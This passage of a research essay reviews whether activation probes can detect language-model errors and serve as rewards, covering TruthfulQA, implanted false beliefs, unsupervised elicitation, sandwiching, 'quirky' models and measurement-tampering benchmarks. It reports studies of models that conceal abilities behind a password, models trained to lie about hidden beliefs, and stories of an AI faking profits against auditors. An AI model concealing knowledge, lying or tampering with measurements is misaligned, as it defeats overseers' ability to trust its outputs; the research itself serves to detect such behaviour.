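A small advantage can still be useful. The 4-billion-parameter model misjudged 82 conclusions. A probe trained on other logical structures judged 52 of those correctly, but misjudged about 30 that the model had judged correctly. Following the probe would therefore have reduced the number of errors from 82 to 60, for an accuracy of 95.0%.

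Some of the probe's accuracy came from how plausible a conclusion sounded. In the smallest model, a probe could reach an AUROC of 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises. They ruled out plausibility as the explanation most clearly with conclusions that kept the same words but swapped who did what to whom. For those, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them.

### Wrong threshold, missing output or no knowledge

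When a model's answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to work out why.

| Case | AUROC of the logit margin | AUROC of the probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Knowledge missing from the output | Near 0.5 | High | Reading or changing the activations |
| No knowledge found | Low | Low | No readout of this kind |

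The main problem with the 0.6-billion-parameter model is a wrong threshold, though a little knowledge is also missing from its output. The researchers found clearer signs of knowledge missing from the output in a second task, where an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model has to classify a stated final position as correct or incorrect. They used the true endpoints of other routes as the wrong positions so that no position looked more plausible than another.

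On routes of four to six steps, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to extract. On routes of two or three steps, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This gap of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic task, although the probe was much less accurate than it was there. Activations may therefore be most useful where a model has partly worked out an answer, rather than where it is most reliable.

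A low probe score doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge, and the diagnostic scheme doesn't cover every way an output can fail. When the researchers asked the 4-billion-parameter model to answer with arbitrary letters instead of "yes" and "no", the margin's AUROC was 0.03 under one arrangement, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse order. Reversing the margin's sign would raise the AUROC to 0.97, but a few clean labels would be needed to know that it should be reversed.

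Activations can also add information when a model conceals what it knows. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tried to distinguish answers a model was concealing from answers it didn't know, using a model that revealed its abilities only when given a password. The AUROC was 0.892 using activations, 0.845 using the model's outward behaviour and 0.929 using both.

### When a probe reads the wording or the difficulty

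In a yes-or-no task, a probe has little to read besides the verdict. When a model writes freely, its text can indicate whether it is right. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and compared probes with ten simple features of the text, such as length, format and completeness. With labels based on keyword matching, the text features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. With more careful labels from two other language models, the features reached 0.947 on the 4-billion-parameter model and the probe 0.818.

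The probe was accurate because the models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Its accuracy was therefore not evidence that the activations contained knowledge missing from the text, though they may have.

The keyword labels also depended partly on an answer's wording, so anything that tracked the wording could predict them. Labels from hurried raters who favour precise citations have the same flaw, so a high AUROC against those labels would not show whether the probe had detected the truth.

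Question difficulty can also mislead researchers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to predict from the beginning of an answer whether its conclusion would be correct. Adding activations to the model's token probabilities raised the AUROC by 0.153. Once the baseline also included simple features of the question, the activations added only about 0.05.

Comparing two answers to the same question removes this problem, since the question's difficulty is the same for both. Across 73 such pairs, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of them, against 52% for the baseline. But the conclusion also tended to come later in correct answers than in incorrect ones, and the probe's signal varied with this difference.

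*Masked by Consensus* (2026) used a different control, predicting one model's correctness from *another* model's activations. On randomly chosen questions, this worked about as well as using the model's own activations. In cases where the models disagreed, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics.

For a reward, it doesn't matter much which model's activations contain the right answer, because a developer can run a policy's text through any model. But the result does mean that a successful probe on the policy is weak evidence that the policy has special access to its own mistakes.

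### Recall or truth?

A model might also represent whether it is recalling something rather than whether what it recalls is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal states mainly reflect recall. For example, many texts connect Barack Obama with Chicago. That association helps a model correctly say where he lived before he became president, but it may also lead the model to say he was born there. The model uses similar internal steps for both answers, so a probe has little basis for distinguishing them.

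To test this, the researchers asked LLaMA-3-8B to complete 12,293 factual sentences, and it got 3,506 right. They then stopped the network from attending to the subject's name and measured how much its prediction changed. They classed 1,406 wrong answers as *associated* errors because these depended on the name more than the average correct answer did. The other 7,381 were *unassociated* errors, guesses that had little to do with the subject.

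They repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B and measured how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers:

| AUROC | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Part of this difference follows from how the researchers sorted the errors, because they classed an error as associated if it depended on the subject's name, as correct answers do. But associated errors also resembled correct answers when the researchers disturbed parts of the network they had not used for sorting.

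Cheang and colleagues are right about what the probes mainly detect, but an AUROC of 0.69 is still better than guessing. The answer's probability was useless on the same errors, so the activations contained some information that the probability lacked. P(True) might have recovered part of that information, because it has the model check an answer rather than produce one, but the study left out methods that question the model in this way.

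Fine-tuning had the same limitation as the probes. When the researchers trained LLaMA to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of such questions. When they trained it on questions that led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones.

These results are encouraging for the case of the hurried raters and the invented trial. A made-up citation resembles an unassociated error because the model has no real trial to recall, and probes detect such errors well. The answer's probability also detects them fairly well, so the company might not need a probe. The myth that shaving thickens hair looks more like an associated error, since many web pages link the two. The available signals are much weaker for such errors, and they may track common belief rather than truth.

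Associated errors are also more common on popular subjects. They made up 14% of LLaMA's answers about the most popular group of subjects and 1% of its answers about the least popular. A test set full of obscure names would therefore make a probe look more useful than it would be on the subjects people usually ask about.

### When a reward needs the activations

Villuri and colleagues' threshold correction cannot explain the gap in *Inside-Out* because adding the same number to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged, and $K$ depends only on the ranking. The fair comparison is between the two studies' rankings. In the logic task, the probe's AUROC was about 9% higher than the margin's in the smallest model and 1% higher in the largest. Gekhman and colleagues found relative gaps of 14% to 57% in models with seven to nine billion parameters, so model size does not explain the gap either.

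The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Villuri and colleagues put everything the model needed in the prompt, while Gekhman and colleagues asked it to recall obscure facts. The choice of baseline matters less here than in the earlier studies, because P(True) and the yes-or-no margin both come from prompting the model to check a proposed answer. If "True" and "False" receive nearly all the probability, P(True) is close to the sigmoid of their margin, so the two measures give almost the same ranking.

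The probe's training may also matter. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions the model could already answer, pairing its correct answer with a wrong one to the same question. This suits their test well because it teaches the probe to compare answers rather than recognise difficult questions. However, the probe had about 2,000 training questions, while P(True) had none. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT2-XL suggests that the same labels could also have improved the model's output.

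Policy training also depends mainly on how answers rank, and subtracting the average reward for each prompt removes any offset common to all its answers. A developer could therefore use the raw logit margin as a reward without correcting the threshold. Converting the margin to a probability first would be a mistake if the margins were far from zero. Margins of 4 and 6, for example, become probabilities of 0.982 and 0.998, which leaves almost no difference to reward.

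The probe in the Volvo example has the opposite weakness. It ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, as a reward should, but gives them scores of only 0.465 and 0.080. If the company used the probe to flag answers scoring below 0.5 as errors, it would flag every candidate.

A developer with a few hundred clean labels should first test how well the output scores do by measuring the margin or P(True), trying worked examples and some reasoning, and fine-tuning the model's answers on the same labels. Reading activations is worth the extra work where a probe still ranks answers better on questions held out from all of these steps. In these experiments, the probe's advantage was clearest on obscure facts, short routes that the model had only partly worked out, and associated errors, where the probe was still not very reliable.

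The held-out questions should include many that raters got wrong. At 8 billion parameters, the probe's average advantage of 0.008 might come from a large improvement on those questions, or from small improvements on questions that any rater could have answered.

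## Errors that raters and training text share

Raters who believe that shaving makes hair grow back thicker learned it from the same culture that produced the model's training text. If the model's concept of truth comes from that text, a reward based on its activations could repeat the raters' mistake. That depends on whether the network represents "true" separately from "widely believed", and on whether a developer can tell which of the two a probe detects.

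### A test built from misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures how often language models repeat popular misconceptions. It distinguishes two reasons for a false answer. A model that gets a long multiplication wrong hasn't learned enough from its training text, so a larger model should do better. But a model that repeats the claim that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck may have learned the text very well, because people often write this. The paper calls such answers *imitative falsehoods*, meaning false answers that are likely given the training text.

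TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. Of these, 437 remained from a first set after the questions that the largest version of GPT-3 consistently got right were dropped. The other 380 were written later and not tested on the model first.

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. But an answer such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative. One person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and about two minutes for each, scored 94% and 87% on the same measures. These scores therefore measure what someone can look up rather than what the public believes.

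Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues selected the questions in a way that put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the same trend appeared in model families they hadn't used for the selection. Larger models also did better on questions with the same form but no misconception, so the wording doesn't explain the trend.

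These results are from 2021, and most of the models were trained only to predict text. Lin and colleagues later added scores for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, and WebGPT, which searches the web. The new training methods and tools improved the scores, so at least some of the early progress came from something other than making models larger. The best model was still far behind the human participant.

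High scores from more recent models are harder to interpret. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so later training text may include them, along with articles that discuss them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, wrote new test statements partly to avoid this contamination. To find the source of an improvement, a researcher could compare base models of different sizes trained on the same text, then compare one model before and after post-training, and repeat both comparisons on misconceptions that no published test contains. If post-training caused the improvement, some of the credit would belong to the people who supplied correct labels.

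### What else a truth probe can detect

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on the activations of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using correctly labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and similar subjects. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts left out of the training data. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were right only 37% to 41% of the time on the negated statements.

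A score this far below 50% suggests that the probes were detecting something that stays the same when a sentence's truth value changes, possibly a familiar association. Both sentences link the earth, the sun and orbiting, so a probe that detects this link would classify both as true. Levinstein and Herrmann did not identify the feature, but this explanation fits what Cheang and colleagues found about recall.

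More varied training data helped only a little. After the researchers added the original versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%.

Negation is easy to test, but other properties are much harder to separate from truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". Researchers have to label their statements correctly, so they tend to choose facts that nobody disputes, and they can't use such facts to tell these properties apart.

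Label-free methods such as Contrast Consistent Search (CCS) can be trained on disputed statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes were right only 50% to 57% of the time. The probes had mostly learned to detect negation. At the last layer, they gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated sentences 0.04, although only about half of each were true.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that "true and commonly believed" could pass the method's consistency check. In practice, this property may do worse than they suggest, because the probe scores a statement and its negation separately. "Shaving thickens hair" is false, and "shaving doesn't thicken hair" isn't commonly believed, so a probe tracking this property would give both 0, for a loss of 1. A probe tracking only common belief would give them 1 and 0, for a loss of 0. On myths, the consistency check can therefore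 penalise "true and commonly believed" while accepting "commonly believed", which doesn't depend on truth.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that Contrast Consistent Search can't rule out any yes-or-no feature of a question. Let $h$ be a feature that is 0 or 1 for each question, such as whether the question was written on a Tuesday. A probe that outputs $h$ for the "yes" version and $1-h$ for the "no" version has a loss of

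$$\big[h-(1-(1-h))\big]^2+\min(h,\,1-h)^2=0$$

which is the lowest possible. The proof doesn't say which feature a probe will find in practice, so the researchers tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind.

Researchers first added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about whether a film review was positive. Label-free probes often learned to detect the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to about 50%. In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

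Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may not have represented Alice's opinion. They might have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. The prompt showed Alice classifying texts by topic and always getting companies wrong because she disliked capitalism, then presented a new text without her answer. Almost half of the Contrast Consistent Search probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given for companies but stayed fairly accurate on other topics. Two other label-free methods mostly gave the right answers.

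Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the right answers. The label-free methods failed because another feature was more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and superstitions, because this helps to predict text on the internet. If so, there are many belief-like features for a probe to find.

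Unlike most popular beliefs, though, Alice's opinions came from the prompt. The instruction-tuned model T5-FLAN-XXL showed a similarly clear effect only when Alice repeated her view several times. These experiments make it plausible that a probe would find the public's opinion, but they don't measure how often this happens when the prompt doesn't mention anyone's opinion.

### Political leaning and questions without an answer

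*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on more natural data. Some methods used no labels. Others trained a probe on correct labels for an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers) in the hope that it would work on harder ones. The paper also tested prompting methods, which score a statement by the model's logit margin between "yes" and "no".

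The LIAR dataset contains statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the factual ones. Almost every method's answers did so even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. The exceptions were methods that combined many probes, each based on a different one of the directions along which the activations for "yes" and "no" varied most.

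The small model may not have known whether many of these statements were true, whereas their political leaning was often clear from the wording. But the combined probes detected factual correctness somewhat better, so lack of knowledge probably isn't the whole explanation. The probe trained on number comparisons also failed. Its labels were clean, but its training data had no examples that separated political leaning from truth.

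More noticeable distractions had larger effects on accuracy. On school maths problems, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when Canavan and colleagues added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2.

They also tested how well each method separated malicious computer commands from safe ones when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. The probe trained on number comparisons didn't use these examples, only a few clean labels from that unrelated task. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. No other method exceeded 0.75 with either model.

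A different problem arises when a question has no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgments. A good method should give extreme scores to correct and incorrect solutions and middling scores to the value judgments. They calculated how much of the variation in scores across an equal mix of the two came from the maths. If a method's scores were equally extreme for both, the share would be about 50%. No label-free or easy-to-hard method reached 60%. Some separated correct from incorrect maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but their scores for the value judgments were about as extreme as those for the maths.

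In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the same experiments, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that one prompting method ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct. The model repeatedly labelled examples, and each round's labels went into the next prompt. The method didn't use a probe, so the problem also affects the model's output scores. If a developer used this method's scores as a reward, training would push the policy towards liberal answers while appearing to reward accuracy.

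The mixture of maths and politics is artificial, and some methods did badly because they learned to tell the two subjects apart. The study also left out fine-tuning and weak-to-strong methods. But none of the techniques it tested was reliable across all the challenges. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would be hard to notice in real use, because developers are most likely to use label-free methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

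Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad studied another kind of statement that a true-or-false probe can't classify properly. They invented names to write sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model can't have learned anything about. Across 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary probes often classified these statements as true or false with high confidence, even though the researchers had added a procedure that let the probes abstain. Probes trained with a third category, "neither", did much better.

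A third category could help with the invented supplement trial, because a model has no information about a trial that never took place. A probe trained only on familiar facts might classify the citation as true with high confidence. The third category wouldn't help much with the shaving example, because a model has plenty of information about shaving, some of it wrong. Testing a probe on invented cities also doesn't show how it would classify a value judgment, which uses familiar words and often has strong support in the training text.

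### Beliefs that researchers implanted

With a real myth, it's hard to know what a model learned and from which pages. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by implanting false facts in a model. For each one, they had a language model write many news articles, textbook passages and other documents describing a world in which it was true. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F.

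The model repeated the claim and also used the false temperature when writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's costs. Telling the model that its recent training had included something false, and asking what it really believed, made only a slight difference. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning didn't consistently help. In one example, Qwen's response mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still recommended 450°F.

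Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 unrelated general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted false claims. Except for the most absurd claims, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. If a developer had used this probe to reward the model, training would have reinforced the implanted errors.

The probe made the same mistake when the researchers asserted the false fact in a persuasive prompt without changing the model's weights. But the model often abandoned prompted claims when challenged, whereas it usually maintained claims it had learned from documents. The probe's output was therefore a poor guide to how firmly the model held a belief.

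A more demanding probe did better. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on correct labels for 59 of the 60, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The probe identified most of the implanted false facts as false, but it missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five plausible false claims about earlier events.

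Even the probe's successes may not have depended on the model still knowing the truth. The probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Slocum and colleagues included true implanted facts to stop the probe from simply detecting synthetic text, but the false facts may still have come with more of these words than the true ones, a difference that wouldn't help the probe detect a widely repeated myth.

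Models that state the opposite of what they believe pose the reverse problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and confirmed them by reading the models' reasoning. Probes and output scores that had detected lies told on instruction were much less accurate on these models. Another language model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in it. Like Slocum and colleagues' results, this is evidence that training can change a probe's output without changing what is true.

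### Why a model might still know better

Implanted facts are an unusually hard case, because all the synthetic documents about a fact present it as true. Real text about shaving includes medical articles and passages that repeat the myth to correct it. Levinstein and Herrmann, despite their doubts about probes, argue that tracking the truth may help a model predict text. The disagreement is about how a model handles conflicting sources.

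Slocum and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models resolved conflicts according to how often a claim appeared or how trustworthy its sources looked. These two rules can give opposite answers. Suppose that 95% of popular pages about shaving would say it thickens hair if that were true, and that 90% say so even though it's false. Each such page then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Suppose also that a medical source would reject the claim 90% of the time if it were false and 10% if it were true. Each rejection then divides the odds by nine.

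If the myth starts at even odds, 20 popular pages repeating it and three medical sources rejecting it make it about 250 times more likely to be false than true. If the pages were independent, about 122 of them would cancel the three rejections. But pages copy one another, so each additional page should count for even less, just as extra raters add little when they all share a mistake.

Next-word prediction doesn't require a model to do this calculation. The model could represent the popular and medical views separately without encoding which is right. A probe trained on clean labels might then track expert opinion, including experts' mistakes.

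A false belief can also be harder to sustain when it conflicts with the rest of a model's knowledge. Slocum and colleagues' absurd facts, such as a false law of gravity, were the least successful, presumably because they contradicted so much else the model had learned. The cake temperature contradicted far less. The most persistent shared errors may therefore be those that contradict little else the model knows.

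Some results on TruthfulQA also suggest that models can distinguish myths from facts. Farquhar and colleagues began the prompt with a description of a professor who researches every answer and avoids common myths. This made label-free probes on Chinchilla more accurate, although the effect was less consistent on other models. They treat this sensitivity as a weakness of the probes, since a measure of the model's knowledge shouldn't depend on the prompt. But the improvement suggests that the activations contained information about which answers were myths, and that the prompt made it easier to find.

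Li and colleagues' best probe, trained on clean labels, also classified most held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly. But nearly all the questions target misconceptions, so a probe could fit many of the labels by learning to recognise answers that contradict popular belief or sound like someone debunking a myth. Such a probe might fail on ordinary facts that most people get right.

### Separating truth from popular belief

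A better test would include statements on which experts and the public disagree, as well as some on which they agree. Each statement needs one label based on checked evidence and another based on a survey of what people believe. LIAR is a useful template because it has two uncorrelated labels for each statement, but its second label is for political leaning rather than public belief.

The following table gives an example of each kind of statement, with invented average scores from a probe.

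| Example | Experts | Public | Average score for this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair grows back after shaving | True | True | 0.90 |
| Shaved hair grows back at its original thickness | True | False | 0.40 |
| Shaving makes hair grow back thicker | False | True | 0.70 |
| Shaving makes hair grow back blue | False | False | 0.10 |

This probe responds more than twice as strongly to popular belief as to truth. True statements score higher than false ones by 0.20 when the public believes both and by 0.30 when it believes neither, an average of 0.25. Believed statements score higher than disbelieved ones by 0.50 when both are true and by 0.60 when both are false, an average of 0.55.

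An ordinary test could easily miss this. Suppose experts and the public agree on 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones, and every statement gets the average score for its kind. The probe's AUROC would be 0.99, but it would always score a popular myth higher than a truth the public disbelieves. Used as a reward, it would train the policy to give the popular answer on the questions that raters get wrong.

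The choice of training labels matters as much as the test. An experimenter could train one probe on the public's labels, a second on correct labels for statements the public gets right, and a third on correct labels for a set that includes some misconceptions, then test all three on misconceptions about new subjects. If the model represents truth or expert opinion separately from popular belief, the third probe should do much better than the other two. If the model represents only popular belief, the third probe might learn the misconceptions in its training data as exceptions but would still get new ones wrong.

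Levinstein and Herrmann's results suggest using equal numbers of positive and negated statements in each of the four kinds, because a true statement about a myth often contains "not". The experimenter should also match the statements for how familiar their subjects are, and compare the probes with the model's output scores and with a version of the model fine-tuned on the same labels.

A probe that passed could still be tracking expert opinion instead of truth. Testing this would require claims that experts accepted when the model's training text ended and that later evidence overturned. Such claims will be rare, and the training text may not have contained enough information to show that they were false. A failure would therefore be hard to interpret, but repeated successes would be strong evidence that the model had correctly inferred something that its training sources got wrong.

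Synthetic documents could help explain the results. Researchers could invent a subject and have most of the documents repeat a false claim about it, while a few reliable-looking ones present evidence against the claim. They could then vary the number of documents that repeat the claim and keep the others the same. If the probe started classifying the claim as true as the repetitions increased, the model would be relying largely on repetition. If the probe kept classifying it as false, there would be more reason to trust it on myths like the one about shaving, which most pages repeat even though corrections exist.

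## Test beds with known answers and misled supervision

Slocum and colleagues knew their probe was wrong about baking cakes because they had invented the false oven temperature themselves. Any test of whether an internal signal corrects its supervisors depends on this advantage. It needs four things:

1. The experimenter knows the ground truth and keeps it out of training.
2. The supervision is wrong in a pattern that a learner could predict. Random slips average out, so beating them proves little.
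3. The model is able to do better than its supervision.
4. Some questions have different answers depending on whether a readout follows the truth or the supervision, and the experimenter scores those questions separately.

Questions that mislead supervisors need separate scoring because overall accuracy can favor a readout that copies the supervisors' errors. Suppose supervisors are right on 900 of 1,000 questions. A readout that copies them exactly is right 90% of the time, while one that follows the truth but errs at random on 15% of questions is right 85% of the time. But on the 100 questions that misled the supervisors, the second readout gets about 85 right and the copy gets none.

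In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) train a model on the ground truth in two ways to check that it can do better. Fine-tuning the whole model may overestimate what it can already do, because it can learn new things during training. Fitting a linear probe may underestimate this, because the probe finds only what a weighted sum of activations can express. If both results are low, a readout's failure is little evidence against it, because the model may not be able to do better.

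The supervisors' mistakes can come from simulated labellers (as in Cundy and Gleave's DolusChat dataset), real people under time pressure, or a rule the experimenter writes.

### Laypeople below, experts above

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which a model knows more than one group of people but less than another. For example, a model might know more medicine than most laypeople but less than specialist doctors. The laypeople supervise its training and the doctors grade the result. The doctors contribute nothing to the training, not even old data, because the aim is to find a method that would still work if there were no doctors.

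Researchers can also create the lower group by handicapping people. They might limit each supervisor's time, or show each one only a 200-token snippet of a long document that the model and the graders can read in full. These handicaps produce rater-pool errors. Choosing supervisors who lack expertise can also produce shared errors, because laypeople bring their own beliefs. For example, the supervisors might think shaving thickens hair, while dermatologists grade the answers. Researchers don't have to plant the myth in the model, because it absorbed whatever it knows or believes about shaving in pretraining.

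That makes sandwiching the most realistic design for shared errors, but it has drawbacks. It grades a whole training method, so to learn anything about a readout, researchers would have to compare a method that uses activations with one that doesn't. It also counts the experts' mistakes as correct answers. And if laypeople and experts disagree because they value different things, it treats the laypeople's values as errors, so it suits questions of fact much better than moral ones.

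Researchers also need to check why ordinary training on the laypeople's labels falls short, which they can do by training a larger model on the same labels. If the larger model does much better, the original model's limited ability was part of the problem, but if it does no better, the labels are the more likely cause.

### A model that errs when it sees "Bob"

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the misled supervisors with written rules. They built 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers, and gave each question both a correct label and a wrong-headed one. The wrong labels are not random. Each set follows a rule that someone might plausibly mistake for the right one, as in these five datasets:

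| Question | Bob's rule | What makes a question hard |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes, if its first digit is one too high and the rest is right | Larger numbers |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes, if it is in the Eastern Hemisphere | A smaller population |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes, if it is the region's largest city | A smaller population |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | Yes, if it appears in the accompanying passage | Other models find it hard |
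| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words | Other models find it hard |

For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned eight open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow the rule when it contained "Bob". This produced 96 "quirky" models in total.

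The most demanding test trained a linear probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. A developer might similarly have checked easy questions, on which the model is truthful, and need a probe that works on hard ones, on which it isn't. On Alice's prompts, the truth matches what the model is about to say, so a probe could learn either. Testing on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, shows which one it learned.

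Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between Bob and Alice the probe recovered, using AUROC against the correct answers. On the hard questions, a probe trained on Bob's own labels averaged 0.53, and a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts averaged 0.87. The best method used pairs of activations, one for each possible answer. With clean labels only for easy questions, it reached 0.79, or 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the training and test questions were equally hard.

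Label-free methods did worse. Contrast Consistent Search recovered 54% when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it to all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. Such methods are attractive mainly because they can use questions nobody is able to label, but here including those questions made the results worse.

The choice of layer also mattered. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer in Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose AUROC, measured as the amount above 0.5, was at least 95% of the best layer's. If the best layer scored 0.90 on Alice's easy questions, for instance, the cutoff would be 0.88. A developer could follow this rule without knowing any of Bob's answers. But the researchers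 chose it partly because middle layers had done better in their experiments, so it still needs testing on models that weren't used to choose it.

The reverse experiment suggests that activations won't correct faulty labels by themselves. The researchers trained probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly. These probes didn't follow the model's answers either. The models apparently represented both the truth and Bob's rule whichever name appeared, and the labels determined which one a probe found. A probe fitted to the hurried raters' verdicts could likewise find the pattern behind those verdicts instead of the truth.

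The averages also combine very different results. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on hemispheres and reviews but 40% on science questions. Its result on capital cities is meaningless because the models hardly learned Bob's mistakes, so the floor (0.89) was almost as high as the ceiling (0.93). This is unfortunate because the capitals rule is the closest of the five in the table to a popular misconception, as people do mistake large cities for capitals.

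Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when the model was untruthful without working out the right answer. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer for Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and measured how far each new question fell from its centre. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The name may explain some of this success, but probably not all, because a detector that relied only on the name should have worked equally well on every dataset. With one common type of probe, the AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.85 on the three datasets where Bob and Alice behaved most alike, and at least 0.94 on the others.

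Quirky models are an easier case than a model trained by misled raters in one respect. Half of their fine-tuning rewarded the correct answer, on prompts that named Alice, so they had to keep computing it. If a company's raters always prefer invented trials, training doesn't require its model to work out the correct answer.

### Real diamonds and fake ones

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research turned the vault problem into a benchmark that replaces the human supervisor with several measurements, each of which can be tampered with.

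In the simplest dataset, every example is a short Python program. A list called a vault starts out containing a diamond, a "protector" and a "robber" take turns changing things, and the program then prints three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description of the contents. An example is a *real positive* if all three measurements indicate a diamond and the vault contains one, and a *fake positive* if all three indicate a diamond but it is gone. For instance, the robber may take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock, while the protector has rewritten the other two measurements to indicate a diamond whatever the vault contains.

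The researchers generated 5,000 trusted programs from simple actions that can't falsify the measurements. They also generated 20,000 untrusted programs, of which 10% were fake positives and 40% were real positives. They fine-tuned a model to predict the measurements and then looked for a readout that scored real positives above fake ones. The readout could use the measurements from any program, but not the ground truth for untrusted programs.

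As in the original vault problem, a probe fitted to the trusted programs could learn either "the diamond is there" or "all the measurements are positive", because both match every label. The most successful method used the untrusted programs on which the measurements disagreed. If the shine and hardness are right but the description contains no diamond, something has probably interfered with the measurements. The researchers trained a probe to tell these programs from trusted ones, then applied it to programs on which all the measurements were positive. It distinguished real from fake diamonds with an AUROC of 0.93. Another probe, which looked for positives that differed from trusted positives, reached 0.91.

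They also chose a threshold without ground truth by treating the scores as a mixture of two bell curves, one for fakes and one for real diamonds. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

This method needs supervisors who make different mistakes. A company could imitate it by having one rater judge a citation's style, another look up the journal and a third search for the trial. Some fabrications would fool one rater but not the others, and a probe could learn to detect fabrications from those cases. With the shaving myth, every rater gives the same wrong answer, so the probe has no disagreement to learn from.

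The other three datasets gave weaker results. One consists of stories in which an AI system has to earn a certain profit and sometimes fakes it. GPT-4 labeled what an auditor would find on the bank's website, on the phone to the bank and in the transaction records. It also labeled whether the money was really there, so the "ground truth" is a model's output. Probes for tampering helped here too, but a probe fitted to the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so it tended to rank fakes above real successes. That probe's training labels were all correct, but they came from simple stories in which some misleading feature went along with success.

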